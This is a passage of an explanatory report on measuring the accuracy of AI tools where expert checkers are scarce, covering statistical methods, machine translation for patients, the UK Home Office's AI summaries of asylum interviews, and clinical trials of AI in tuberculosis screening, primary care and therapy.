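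Models can also agree with one another more than the task justifies. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified pupils' difficulties in maths tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human raters' settled verdict.

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a small model answer medical exam questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

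Consensus works much better in some fields. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found no unanimous errors by four models on 530 maths problems. On 198 hard science questions, the models were unanimously wrong on only four, excluding two grading mistakes. In each of those four, the models made the same mistaken assumption.

None of these experiments measured shared errors in translation. Models might share more errors in languages with little text online, because their developers have to train them on the same few sources. Until someone measures this, disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. Two translations that both give a dose of 500 mg could both be wrong, but if one gives 50 mg and the other 500 mg, at least one is wrong, and software can find the mismatch.

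### Estimating accuracy from patterns of disagreement

Statisticians have long used latent-class methods to estimate raters' error rates without knowing the right answers. The methods are called "latent-class" because each item belongs to a class, such as "good" or "bad", that nobody observes directly.

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for several imperfect raters, who can be people or programs. Applied to translated sentences, it works like this:

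1. Guess which sentences are bad, for example by majority vote.
2. Use those guesses to estimate how often each rater misses a bad sentence or wrongly flags a good one.
3. Recalculate the chance that each sentence is bad, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The method needs at least three raters if nothing else is known. Three raters can produce eight patterns of votes, which give seven independent frequencies for estimating seven unknowns: the share of bad sentences and two error rates for each rater. Two raters give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

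In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter found a way to estimate error rates with only two tests. They used two populations, with the condition more common in one than in the other. If each test is equally accurate in both populations, there are six frequencies and six unknowns.

Suppose a hospital runs two automatic checks, A and B, on 2,000 translated sentences from standard leaflets and 2,000 from notes typed at night. The numbers are invented:

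| Result | Leaflets | Night notes |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks flag the sentence | 121 | 454 |
| Only A flags it | 219 | 306 |
| Only B flags it | 109 | 166 |
| Neither flags it | 1,551 | 1,074 |

For each batch, the method assumes that

share flagged by both = p × a × b + (1 − p) × c × d

Here *p* is the share of bad sentences, *a* and *b* are the chances that A and B flag a bad sentence, and *c* and *d* are the chances that they flag a good one. Similar equations cover the other rows. Assuming that the checks do better than chance, the hospital can solve the equations without any trusted answers. It finds that 10% of the leaflet sentences and 40% of the night sentences are bad, and that A catches 80% of bad sentences and B catches 70%.

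Multiplying *a* by *b* is valid only if the checks err independently, meaning that once we know whether a sentence is bad, A's verdict doesn't help predict B's. Suppose that 15% of the leaflet sentences and 60% of the night sentences are bad, and that a third of the bad sentences in each group are fluent mistakes, such as plausible wrong doses, which both checks treat exactly like good sentences. The table would be the same, so the method would still estimate that 10% and 40% are bad. More data of the same kind would not correct these estimates.

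Analysts can allow for shared errors by adding unknowns to the equations. To solve the equations, they then need more evidence, such as a very different kind of check or some sentences with known answers. Two automatic checks that rely on back-translation are a poor choice, because if back-translation repairs an error, both can miss it.

### Counting the errors that nobody found

Capture-recapture is a simpler way to estimate how many errors remain. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and later make a second catch. If 36 of the 60 fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about 60% of the fish in the lake.

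For translation errors, two checkers take the place of the two catches:

estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

Suppose a set of translations contains 100 errors, and two checkers, A and B, each find 60. If they work independently, B should find about 60% of the errors that A found, or 36. The estimated total is then 60 × 60 / 36 = 100, which is correct even though the two checkers found only 84 different errors.

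If both find the same 60 errors, the estimate is 60 × 60 / 60 = 60. The other 40 errors vanish from the count, and the perfect agreement makes the result look especially trustworthy. Checkers with different strengths cause the opposite mistake:

| Errors found by both | Estimated total (true total: 100) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 180 |
| 36 | 100 |
| 45 | 80 |
| 60 | 60 |

It is safer for a hospital to overestimate the number of errors than to underestimate it, so it makes sense to pair unlike checkers, such as a program that compares numbers and a bilingual nurse. But false alarms raised by only one checker inflate the total, so the hospital still needs a competent checker to confirm that each reported error is real.

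Planting known errors, as Oksanen did in the farm manuals, avoids the need for independent checkers. If the checkers together find 30 of 50 planted errors, they are probably finding about 60% of all errors. If they also find 60 real errors, the estimated total of real errors is 100. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. It is easy to delete "not" from a sentence, but hard to invent the mistakes a model will make in Tigrinya without knowing Tigrinya.

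### Building the missing answer key

A better solution is to find translations that professionals have already made. *OpenWHO* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) uses professional translations of World Health Organization health courses, made for health workers around the world. The researchers got permission to collect the course pages, matched each English page to its translations by course and section number, and split the pages into sentences. Software then paired the sentences by meaning, producing 26,824 pairs in more than 20 languages, including low-resource languages such as Somali and Armenian.

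The courses were behind a login page, so developers were less likely to have collected them as training data. This matters because a model trained on the answers can score well by reproducing them. Merx and colleagues searched two large collections of web text and found course descriptions but no course content. But they have since published the dataset, so later models' training data may include it. A hospital that builds its own answer key should keep at least part of it private.

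*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and several language models on 2,100 sentences in 36 languages. It compared their output with TICO-19, a public set of translations that human translators made during the COVID-19 pandemic. Two scores measured how closely the wording matched, and a system counted as usable if it passed a threshold on both. Among the languages that aid organisations had made a priority, only Khmer and Lingala had a usable system for translation from English. Translations into Tigrinya were borderline at best.

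Some of the high scores may reflect memorization. Google Translate's English-to-Spanish translations scored 59 on sentences from public medical papers but 39 on medical conversations that were not publicly available. Bansal and colleagues caution that some of the groups of sentences are small (only 104 sentences were conversational) and that high scores in Spanish may simply reflect good translation.

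The same test also shows how quickly a result can go out of date. Google's score for translating Somali into English was 57.5 in 2023, 37.1 in 2025 and 59.4 in 2026. A hospital that relied on the 2023 result would have been using a much worse system two years later.

For many languages, the only large translated text is the Bible. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) used Bible verses to test 19 models on 43 Ghanaian languages, 42 of which had never appeared in a major translation test. No model did consistently well across the languages. Bible verses are a useful start, but they don't test whether a model can translate medical instructions such as "take one tablet every eight hours".

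### Correcting automatic scores with a small expert sample

An automatic score becomes more useful once people have judged some of the same translations. Bansal and colleagues asked four people to rate translations into English from 1 to 5, with 3 meaning usable in a crisis. The raters compared each translation with the original English, so they didn't need to know the other language. Their ratings implied thresholds of 45.1 and 23.5, compared with the study's 45 and 30, suggesting that the second was too strict. This was a rough correction, based on seven sets of translations.

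The same approach could work for discharge instructions. If a hospital had professional Tigrinya translations of some notes, a Tigrinya-speaking nurse who read little English could check the machine's versions against them. With the professional translations as an answer key, the nurse could do part of the checking that would otherwise require a bilingual expert.

A sample can also correct an error count. Suppose an automatic check flags 1,000 of 10,000 translated sentences. An expert judges 200 flagged sentences, chosen at random, and finds that 100 are bad. She also judges 200 random sentences that the check passed and finds 6 bad ones. The estimated total is

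1,000 × 50% + 9,000 × 3% = 770

So about 7.7% of the sentences are bad, and the check missed 270 of them. The second sample is needed because an expert who looked only at flagged sentences would never find those 270. Because that sample is small, the number missed could plausibly be from about 100 to 580.

Some systems use questions with known answers to decide when to withhold an answer. Wang and colleagues tested unanimous answers by showing the model evidence against them, since wrong answers were more likely to change. They then set a cutoff using questions with known answers. With a target error rate of at most 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9% of those wrong. The 15% limit is guaranteed only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the cutoff, so a hospital could not set the cutoff using leaflets and then rely on it for night notes.

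The sample size depends on how rare harmful errors need to be. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding none in *n* random sentences is (1 − r)^n. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of sentences contain a harmful error, an expert must check 299 sentences and find none. For a stricter target of one harmful error in 640 sentences, or about one faulty page in 100, she must check more than 1,900, again finding none. At a minute per sentence, the first target takes about 5 hours and the second about 32. The hospital would have to repeat the work for each language and whenever the system changed substantially.

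## Why do failures stay unreported after deployment, and how can they be found?

The owner of an AI tool learns of an error from a complaint only if somebody notices the error, traces it to the tool and reports it. Where nobody can judge the output, all three are unlikely, so the tool can harm people regularly while its owner receives almost no complaints. The owner therefore has to look for errors rather than wait for people to report them.

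### How 500 errors become one report

Suppose a hospital's translation tool makes 500 harmful errors in a year. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Step | Share that gets this far | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| The tool makes a harmful error | – | 500 |
| Somebody notices that something is wrong | 10% | 50 |
| They trace it to the translation | 20% | 10 |
| They report it | 10% | 1 |

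The hospital could easily have received no reports. If each error independently has a 1 in 500 chance of leading to a report, 500 errors would produce none 37% of the time, and even 1,500 would produce none 5% of the time. A lack of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that the tool is safe.

Failures can go unreported for ordinary reasons. If a patient's instructions, translated into Tigrinya, give the wrong number of tablets, she may never learn of the error. If she gets worse, she and her doctor may blame the illness or assume she misread the instructions. If she does suspect the translation, she has to complain to a hospital where nobody speaks her language.

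Changes in the number of reports are also hard to interpret. If the hospital printed "translated by a machine" on every page, patients might trace 80% of the errors they noticed to the tool, instead of 20%. Reports would rise from one a year to four, even though the tool was making no more errors. If an upgrade made the tool more fluent but no more accurate, people might notice only 2% of errors, and the hospital would receive about one report every five years. A manager comparing complaints before and after the upgrade would wrongly conclude that it had reduced errors.

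Reports also distort which errors seem common. A patient is much more likely to report a translation that says "eat it as food" than a plausible wrong dose. Reports don't include the total number of pages the tool translated, so even an accurate collection of incidents cannot give an error rate.

A verified report can still prove that a kind of error occurs and help the hospital find similar errors. For example, Google Translate tends to turn "antibiotic" into "insecticide" in Tigrinya. One complaint about this would justify searching for every Tigrinya page whose English original mentioned an antibiotic, then calling the patients who received those pages. The hospital can do this only if it has kept the pages.

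### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The British Home Office has a well-documented reporting problem of this kind. Asylum caseworkers used to pick out the important facts from interview transcripts themselves. Since April 2026 they have all had access to the Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which uses GPT-4o to produce a short summary of each transcript. The transcript and the summary are both in English, so any trained caseworker can check the summary for errors. Errors are hard to find because of the way the Home Office uses the tool.

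The claimant is best placed to notice a mistake, because she knows what happened. But Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, pointed out in June 2026 that claimants cannot see or correct the summaries of their interviews. In August the responsible minister, Anna Turley, wrote that asylum seekers "are not specifically told" about the use of AI in their claims. A claimant who finds a false statement in her refusal letter will probably blame the official or the interpreter, because she doesn't know that a summary exists.

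That leaves the caseworker to catch errors in the summaries. In *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament, Turley's predecessor stated the Home Office's position that the tool cannot decide a claim and that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding one. If they follow that rule carefully, they should notice when a summary contradicts the transcript.

Caseworkers probably won't always check an AI summary of an asylum interview against the transcript. A transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the summaries in the Home Office pilot did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than those without it, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The newsletter writer theslowai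 argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the minutes saved are reading time, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript.

The argument is plausible but not conclusive. People read faster when they already know the outline of a story, and caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. None of the 11 people interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions. But they couldn't have known about errors they had missed, and the Home Office did not report testing whether they would notice a false statement in a summary.

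Norris also pointed to the regular quality checks on asylum decisions, which assess whether the caseworker considered every document. Those checks do not cover the summary itself, and they already had problems before the summaries were introduced. Tuckett (2026) calculated in the official inspector's report, *An inspection of asylum casework*, that only 54% of the decisions sampled in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory. The Home Office's own figure was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers were supposed to check the work of the specialists who assess quality, but in some offices they did not. In a survey, 84% of decision makers said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output over its quality.

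Few caseworkers had the tool at the time, so it did not cause these problems. The problems matter because the Home Office relies on hurried staff and a weak system of checks to catch the tool's mistakes. They also show that the earlier, human process was far from perfect. A blind comparison of human and AI summaries would show whether the tool does better, and the Home Office already employs everyone needed for the comparison.

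Caseworkers who spot a bad summary can report it to a dedicated email inbox. According to theslowai, who cites a freedom of information response, the inbox received seven reports in four months.

### What the Home Office found when it looked

In the pilot, which ran in two phases between May and October 2024, technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. This review compared decisions made without a summary to decisions made with one that a specialist had approved. It does not show how caseworkers would perform with the summaries that the specialists removed.

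Even among users of the approved summaries, 23% were not fully confident in the information. That appears to be 6 of 26 survey respondents, so the figure is only a rough guide.

After the national launch, the Home Office stopped checking every summary and reviewed a sample. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that subject experts checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and that 22% failed the first review. That matches the 45 failures given by theslowai, since 45/203 is 22.2%. If the sample was random, the approximate 95% confidence interval is:

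p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 22.2% ± 5.7 percentage points

So the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 28%. But there are at least two other ways to count the failures. Theslowai gives 139 passes alongside the 45 failures, which leaves 19 summaries unexplained. In a second review, 30 of 56 summaries failed. Open Rights Group divides those 30 by the whole sample, which assumes that the summaries without a second review were fit for use.

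| How to count | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-review failures only | 30 of 203 | 15% | 10% to 20% |
| First-review failures | 45 of 203 | 22% | 16% to 28% |
| First-review failures plus all 19 unexplained | 64 of 203 | 32% | 25% to 38% |

The experts' procedure is unclear. The second review covered 56 summaries and only 45 had failed, so it cannot have been just a recheck of the failures. If it was a more careful look at all the doubtful summaries, 15% may be the best estimate. Every count gives a rate higher than the pilot's 9%, though the lowest is close enough that chance could explain much of the difference.

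The two standards also differed. The pilot removed summaries with missing information, but according to theslowai, a summary could leave out key facts and still pass under the later rules. An omission can be as damaging as a false statement if the missing fact is the reason someone fears returning home. The later failure rate might have been even higher under the pilot's standard.

The confidence intervals account for chance but not for biased selection. The Home Office calls this checking "dip sampling", a term that does not specify how reviewers chose the summaries. If they took whatever came first, or drew mostly from a few offices, the sampled summaries could be better or worse than the rest. Drawing at random from a complete list of summaries would prevent this bias with almost no extra work.

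Open Rights Group also objects that the Home Office checked just 0.3% of summaries. This figure is approximate because it divides the 203 checked summaries by an estimated 70,000 cases processed over the period, and it would be higher if some of those cases had no summary. The percentage hardly matters for estimating the failure rate, since a random sample of 203 gives nearly the same margin of error whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 7 million. The objection is much stronger as a concern about protecting claimants. In the pilot, a specialist checked every summary before it reached a caseworker, but after the launch about 99.7% of summaries had no such check.

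These numbers also give a rough estimate of how often staff report a bad summary. If the tool produced 70,000 summaries and 22% were unfit for use, the inbox received about one report for every 2,200 unfit summaries. If it produced only 10,000, the figure would be about one in 320. Either way, the seven emails gave the Home Office no indication of the share of unfit summaries it found in its own sample. Some caseworkers probably noticed a mistake and ignored the summary without reporting it.

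This does not prove that anyone was wrongly refused asylum because of a summary. A failed summary does no harm if the caseworker reads the transcript properly. But with a failure rate of even 15%, the Home Office's case depends almost entirely on that reading, which it has not tested. It has no plans for an independent audit because, it says, the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That seems a reason to audit them sooner, and the Home Office itself had recommended continuous monitoring early in any wider rollout.

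Open Rights Group wants the department to suspend the tool and commission an independent audit. Checking every summary, as the pilot did, would be a less drastic way to protect claimants in the meantime, but it would use up some of the time the tool saves.

There is even less evidence about a second tool, Asylum Policy Search, which summarises official information about conditions in claimants' home countries. In April Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing it. By August the testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. A mistake in its summaries could affect many claims from the same country, and claimants don't know about this tool either.

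### Finding errors that nobody reports

An audit needs a complete record. For each translation, a hospital would have to store the English text, the output, the language, the date and the version of the tool. It can do this easily with an approved system, but it cannot when a doctor pastes a note into a public website. The Home Office has a similar gap, because an audit of its official AI summaries would miss staff's use of other tools. Tuckett found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, and 38 of 252 surveyed decision makers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones.

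With a record in place, the hospital can send randomly chosen pages to a bilingual expert. The expert can work remotely and after the patient has left, so a hospital in California could use a Tigrinya translator in London. A computer should choose the pages, because staff might avoid the messy ones. The hospital should also remove patients' names and ask a second expert to mark some of the same pages to see how often the two agree. If the first expert finds a wrong dose within a day or two, the hospital may still have time to phone the patient.

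The equivalent check for an asylum summary is to compare it with the transcript. But a summary can be faithful to a transcript that is itself wrong, as with DH, the Somali driver, and only the recording would reveal the error.

Organisations that rely on human reviewers also need to know what share of errors those reviewers catch, which they can measure by planting errors. If a hospital inserts 60 errors into machine drafts and its interpreters find 45, they catch about 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 86%. Staff should know that these tests happen but not which drafts contain the planted errors, and someone must remove any remaining errors before a patient gets the page.

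The Home Office could use the same method to test its central claim. It could delete a key fact from some summaries of closed cases and add a false one to others, then ask caseworkers to review them under normal time pressure. No live claim would be at risk. If caseworkers caught nearly all the changes, that would be good evidence that they read the transcripts. If they caught half, a failure rate of 22% would leave about 11 uncorrected summaries in every 100, assuming that real failures are as easy to spot as planted ones.

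Hospitals can also ring a random sample of patients a day or two after they go home. The caller asks, through an interpreter, how many tablets they are taking, how often, and what would make them come back to the hospital, then compares the answers with the English note. These calls can uncover failures even when the patient suspects nothing. They also pick up misunderstandings that a translator checking the written translation would never see. But people forget correct instructions too, so the hospital should make the same calls to patients who had a professional translation, for comparison.

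Unanswered calls can make the measured failure rate misleading. Suppose the hospital calls 100 patients, 60 answer, and 6 of those have misunderstood something important. The rate is 10% among those who answered, but for all 100 it could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 40 misunderstood anything important, to 46%, if all of them did. Patients who are back in hospital may be among those who don't answer, so the caller should try again and check the hospital's records.

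For asylum claims, the conversation could take place before the decision. An interpreter would read the summary back to the claimant, much as a court interpreter read a Kurdish man's statement back to him at his appeal. This would take time, but it would also address a concern in a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, that leaving applicants unable to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data may breach data protection law.

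Hospitals and governments can also link the AI's outputs to what happened later. A hospital could compare return visits among patients with machine and professional translations. The Home Office could compare refusals, and appeals against them, in cases with and without an AI summary. Outcomes matter more than errors on a page, but they are an insensitive way to detect those errors. Suppose 10% of patients return within a week anyway, and mistranslations raise this to 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the hospital would need nearly 15,000 patients in each group, which it might reach for Spanish but never for Tigrinya.

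The groups must also be similar. Doctors may use the machine mostly at night, when patients are sicker, in which case the translation would not be the cause of the extra return visits. The asylum figures have the same weakness. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the monthly number of initial decisions fell by about 42% after April 2026, compared with the same period a year earlier, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29%. These figures undermine ministers' claims of greater efficiency, but they don't show that the AI slowed anything down, since staffing and priorities may also have changed.

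Some outcomes never reach the organisation. A patient may go to a different hospital, and a person wrongly sent back to danger may be unable to appeal. Other outcomes reach the organisation but not the staff who made the decisions. Tuckett found that since a change of computer system, the Home Office had been unable to give its decision-making units data on appeal outcomes. The Home Office expected to fix this by the end of 2025. Until these units can see which refusals judges overturned, they are unlikely to notice that a summary contributed to one of them.

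### How many clean checks are enough?

Suppose an expert checks *n* random pages and finds no harmful errors. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of such a clean sample is again (1 − r)^n. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *r* is small, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

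| Clean checks | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A hospital needs to check about 300 pages and find no harmful errors to support a claim that fewer than 1 page in 100 contains one. Finding none in 30 pages is still compatible with harm to one patient in ten. Checking 300 sentences would not be enough, because each page contains several.

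If the expert finds one harmful error, the limit becomes about 4.7/n, and the hospital needs roughly 470 checks to support the same claim. With two errors it needs about 630. The hospital should fix the number of checks in advance, because an auditor who keeps adding checks until the result looks good may get that result by luck.

The limit must also account for harmful errors that the expert misses. If planted errors show that she catches only 75% of harmful errors, the limit rises to 3/(0.75n), so she must check about 400 pages instead of 300 to reach the same limit.

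### Why each language needs its own sample

Suppose that 98% of a hospital's machine-translated pages are in Spanish and 2% are in Somali. None of the Spanish pages contain harmful errors, but 30% of the Somali ones do, which makes the overall rate 0.6%. An auditor who checks 300 pages at random will see only about six in Somali, and about 16% of the time will find no harmful errors at all. The hospital would then correctly announce that fewer than 1% of its pages are harmful, even though nearly a third of its Somali-speaking patients would be receiving a harmful page.

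Six Somali pages without errors provide very little evidence on their own, because the 95% upper limit on the error rate is still 39%. The rule of three gives 50%, but it is inaccurate for very small samples. The example is also milder than the Seattle hospital's results for Somali.

The Home Office has a similar problem. Its tool summarises English transcripts, but may do worse with stilted interpreted English, unfamiliar names or unusual kinds of persecution. If 10 of the 203 summaries concerned people from one country and 2 of those failed, the true failure rate for that country could be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The Home Office acknowledged that its pilot was too small to test every group for differences in outcomes, and recommended monitoring these differences after launch.

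To check each language separately, a hospital that uses a tool in 12 languages would need 3,600 clean pages. At a minute per sentence and about 6.5 sentences a page, checking them would take roughly 390 hours of expert time, or ten weeks of full-time work. Hospitals using the same version could divide up the languages and share the results, as long as each also checked some of its own notes, since clinicians differ in how they write.

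For the rarest languages, a hospital may never have 300 real pages to check. One that discharges 20 Khmu speakers a year would need 15 years to collect that many. It could instead use the tool to translate 300 old English notes into Khmu and have an expert mark the translations before any patient relies on the tool. With so few pages, it could also have someone check all 20 real ones soon after discharge and ring any patient whose page was wrong.

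## What have trials shown where specialists were missing?

Researchers have tested AI in clinics, therapy and classrooms where specialists were scarce, and many of the results favour the AI. In one Chinese city, software found three times as many tuberculosis cases on chest X-rays as radiologists had. In Nairobi, clinicians with an AI assistant made fewer errors, but a later randomised trial did not find that their patients recovered more often.

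The strength of each result depends on the comparator and on how the researchers decided what counted as success.

| Setting | Comparator | What decided success |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays for tuberculosis | Radiologists' original reports | A laboratory test for the bacteria |
| Clinics in Nairobi | Staff of the same clinics without the AI | Doctors' ratings, then patients' recovery |
| A therapy chatbot | A waiting list | Patients' own answers about their symptoms |
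| After-school tutoring in Nigeria | No after-school programme | A written exam |

### Tuberculosis: a test that needs no X-ray reader

Tuberculosis usually leaves signs on a chest X-ray, but many of the places where it is common have few radiologists. Detection software gives each X-ray a score, and people who score above a cutoff go on to have their sputum tested. A laboratory looks for the bacteria's DNA, with a test such as Xpert, or tries to grow the bacteria in a culture. The result doesn't depend on how anyone reads the X-ray, so it can serve as the reference standard even where no radiologist is available.

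In *Evaluating InferVision’s Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) compared the software's scores on 1,890 X-rays with Xpert or culture results. They then chose the cutoff at which the software caught the World Health Organization (WHO) target share of true cases.

The same kind of test can also measure the human baseline. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* reran software on the X-rays of 93,319 patients from 39 local health facilities in Yichang, China. Laboratory tests had confirmed tuberculosis in 273 of the patients. The software flagged 229 of them (84%), while the radiologists' original reports had identified 70 (26%).

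Those figures leave out false alarms. Software could find all 273 cases by flagging every X-ray. If the tested software wrongly flagged 5% of the other patients (an invented figure), it would raise about 4,650 false alarms alongside the 229 real cases, and the clinics would need nearly 4,900 sputum tests. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) therefore treats the cutoff and the capacity for further testing as part of the software's value. The Yichang study also used old X-rays, so it didn't get anyone treated sooner, and its 273 cases exclude anyone with tuberculosis who was never tested.

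Expert readings would have been a weaker reference standard. In *Development of an expert-annotated chest X-ray dataset to support AI validation*, six doctors certified in the US to classify chest X-rays agreed only fairly well on which findings fitted tuberculosis (0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the X-rays they called unremarkable, 83% came from people without the disease. The other 17% came from people with tuberculosis, and a study that relied on the doctors' readings alone would have counted many of them as healthy.

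The Xpert laboratory test sometimes finds only a trace of bacterial DNA, and doctors are unsure what that means. *Accuracy of computer-aided detection of chest x-rays for pulmonary tuberculosis* dealt with this by repeating the tests over three months in patients who had not started treatment, which can settle cases that a single test cannot.

WHO says that software "may be used in place of human readers" when screening people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence. WHO made it in 2021, after analysing three products, and kept it in a later guideline (WHO, 2025). By June 2025 WHO had approved six products, according to a notice reposted in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). The software can replace the reader partly because people whose X-rays it flags still have a sputum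 test before they are diagnosed, but that test doesn't protect people whom the software wrongly clears.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi, but no clear gain in health

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship but is not a doctor. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the medical record as the clinical officer fills it in. A green signal means the tool found no concerns, and a yellow one comes with advice. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can still overrule it.

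*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the others worked without it. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

The last two columns of this table are calculated from the paper's relative reductions and its estimates of how many visits it takes to prevent one error.

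| Kind of error | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 28% | 19% |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 57% | 49% |

The doctors often disagreed about what counted as an error, with agreement of only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance. Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement. A bigger concern is that the doctors judged written records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end), so some of the gain may come from better notes rather than better care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

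At first, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert was about the same whether clinicians could see AI Consult's alerts or the tool only recorded them silently. Penda then fixed the tool's slow responses, coached staff and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

Patients reported similar outcomes in both groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

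Patients who were prescribed inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medicine (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they had got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that measured safety by how many patients sought care elsewhere could therefore mistake bad prescribing for good.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One patient died in each group, and the tool had produced red alerts about both. In the group without AI, the clinician could not see the alerts. In the AI group, the death came early in the rollout, when alerts did not appear reliably. The reports cover only problems that somebody noticed, so they cannot rule out hidden failures.

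A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured recovery more thoroughly. It randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. Six Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which group a patient was in, decided whether treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis.

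Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the result because the two groups were unevenly split across clinics. At one clinic, for example, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. If failures were more common at clinics where more patients were in the AI group, the raw figures would make the AI look worse than it was.

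The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The family doctors also rated clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans as better with AI. Higher-rated plans may take longer than 14 days to affect health, or may affect it only slightly, since many primary care patients recover anyway.

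The paper's abstract calls the AI assistance "safe", but the discussion warns that the trial could not detect rare harms. Reviewers attributed none of the serious adverse events to the tool. By the rule of three, finding none among 4,693 patients is still compatible with a rate as high as about one in 1,560, even if the reviewers would have recognised every case. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that rate could mean about 250 serious harms. The panel also reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

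The clinicians were supposed to catch such mistakes, but their judgement was unreliable. They ignored 23% of the reviewed alerts and only partly followed 57%. The panel thought their decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified in only 28% of cases. A patient without a clinician would not have even this protection.

### What a waiting list adds to the result

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the Therabot study as the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) report the study in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults who had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

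Depression scores come from the participants' own answers to nine questions and run from 0 to 27. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a detailed review of the trial, gives the average improvements:

| Time | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 6.1 points | 2.6 points | 3.5 points |
| 8 weeks | 7.9 points | 4.2 points | 3.7 points |

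At four weeks, the difference was 0.84 standard deviations for anxiety and 0.82 for worries about weight. A standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary, and researchers usually call differences of this size large.

The waiting-list group was useful because people often volunteer for a trial when they feel especially bad and then improve anyway. Without that group, a reader might have credited Therabot with the full 6.1 points.

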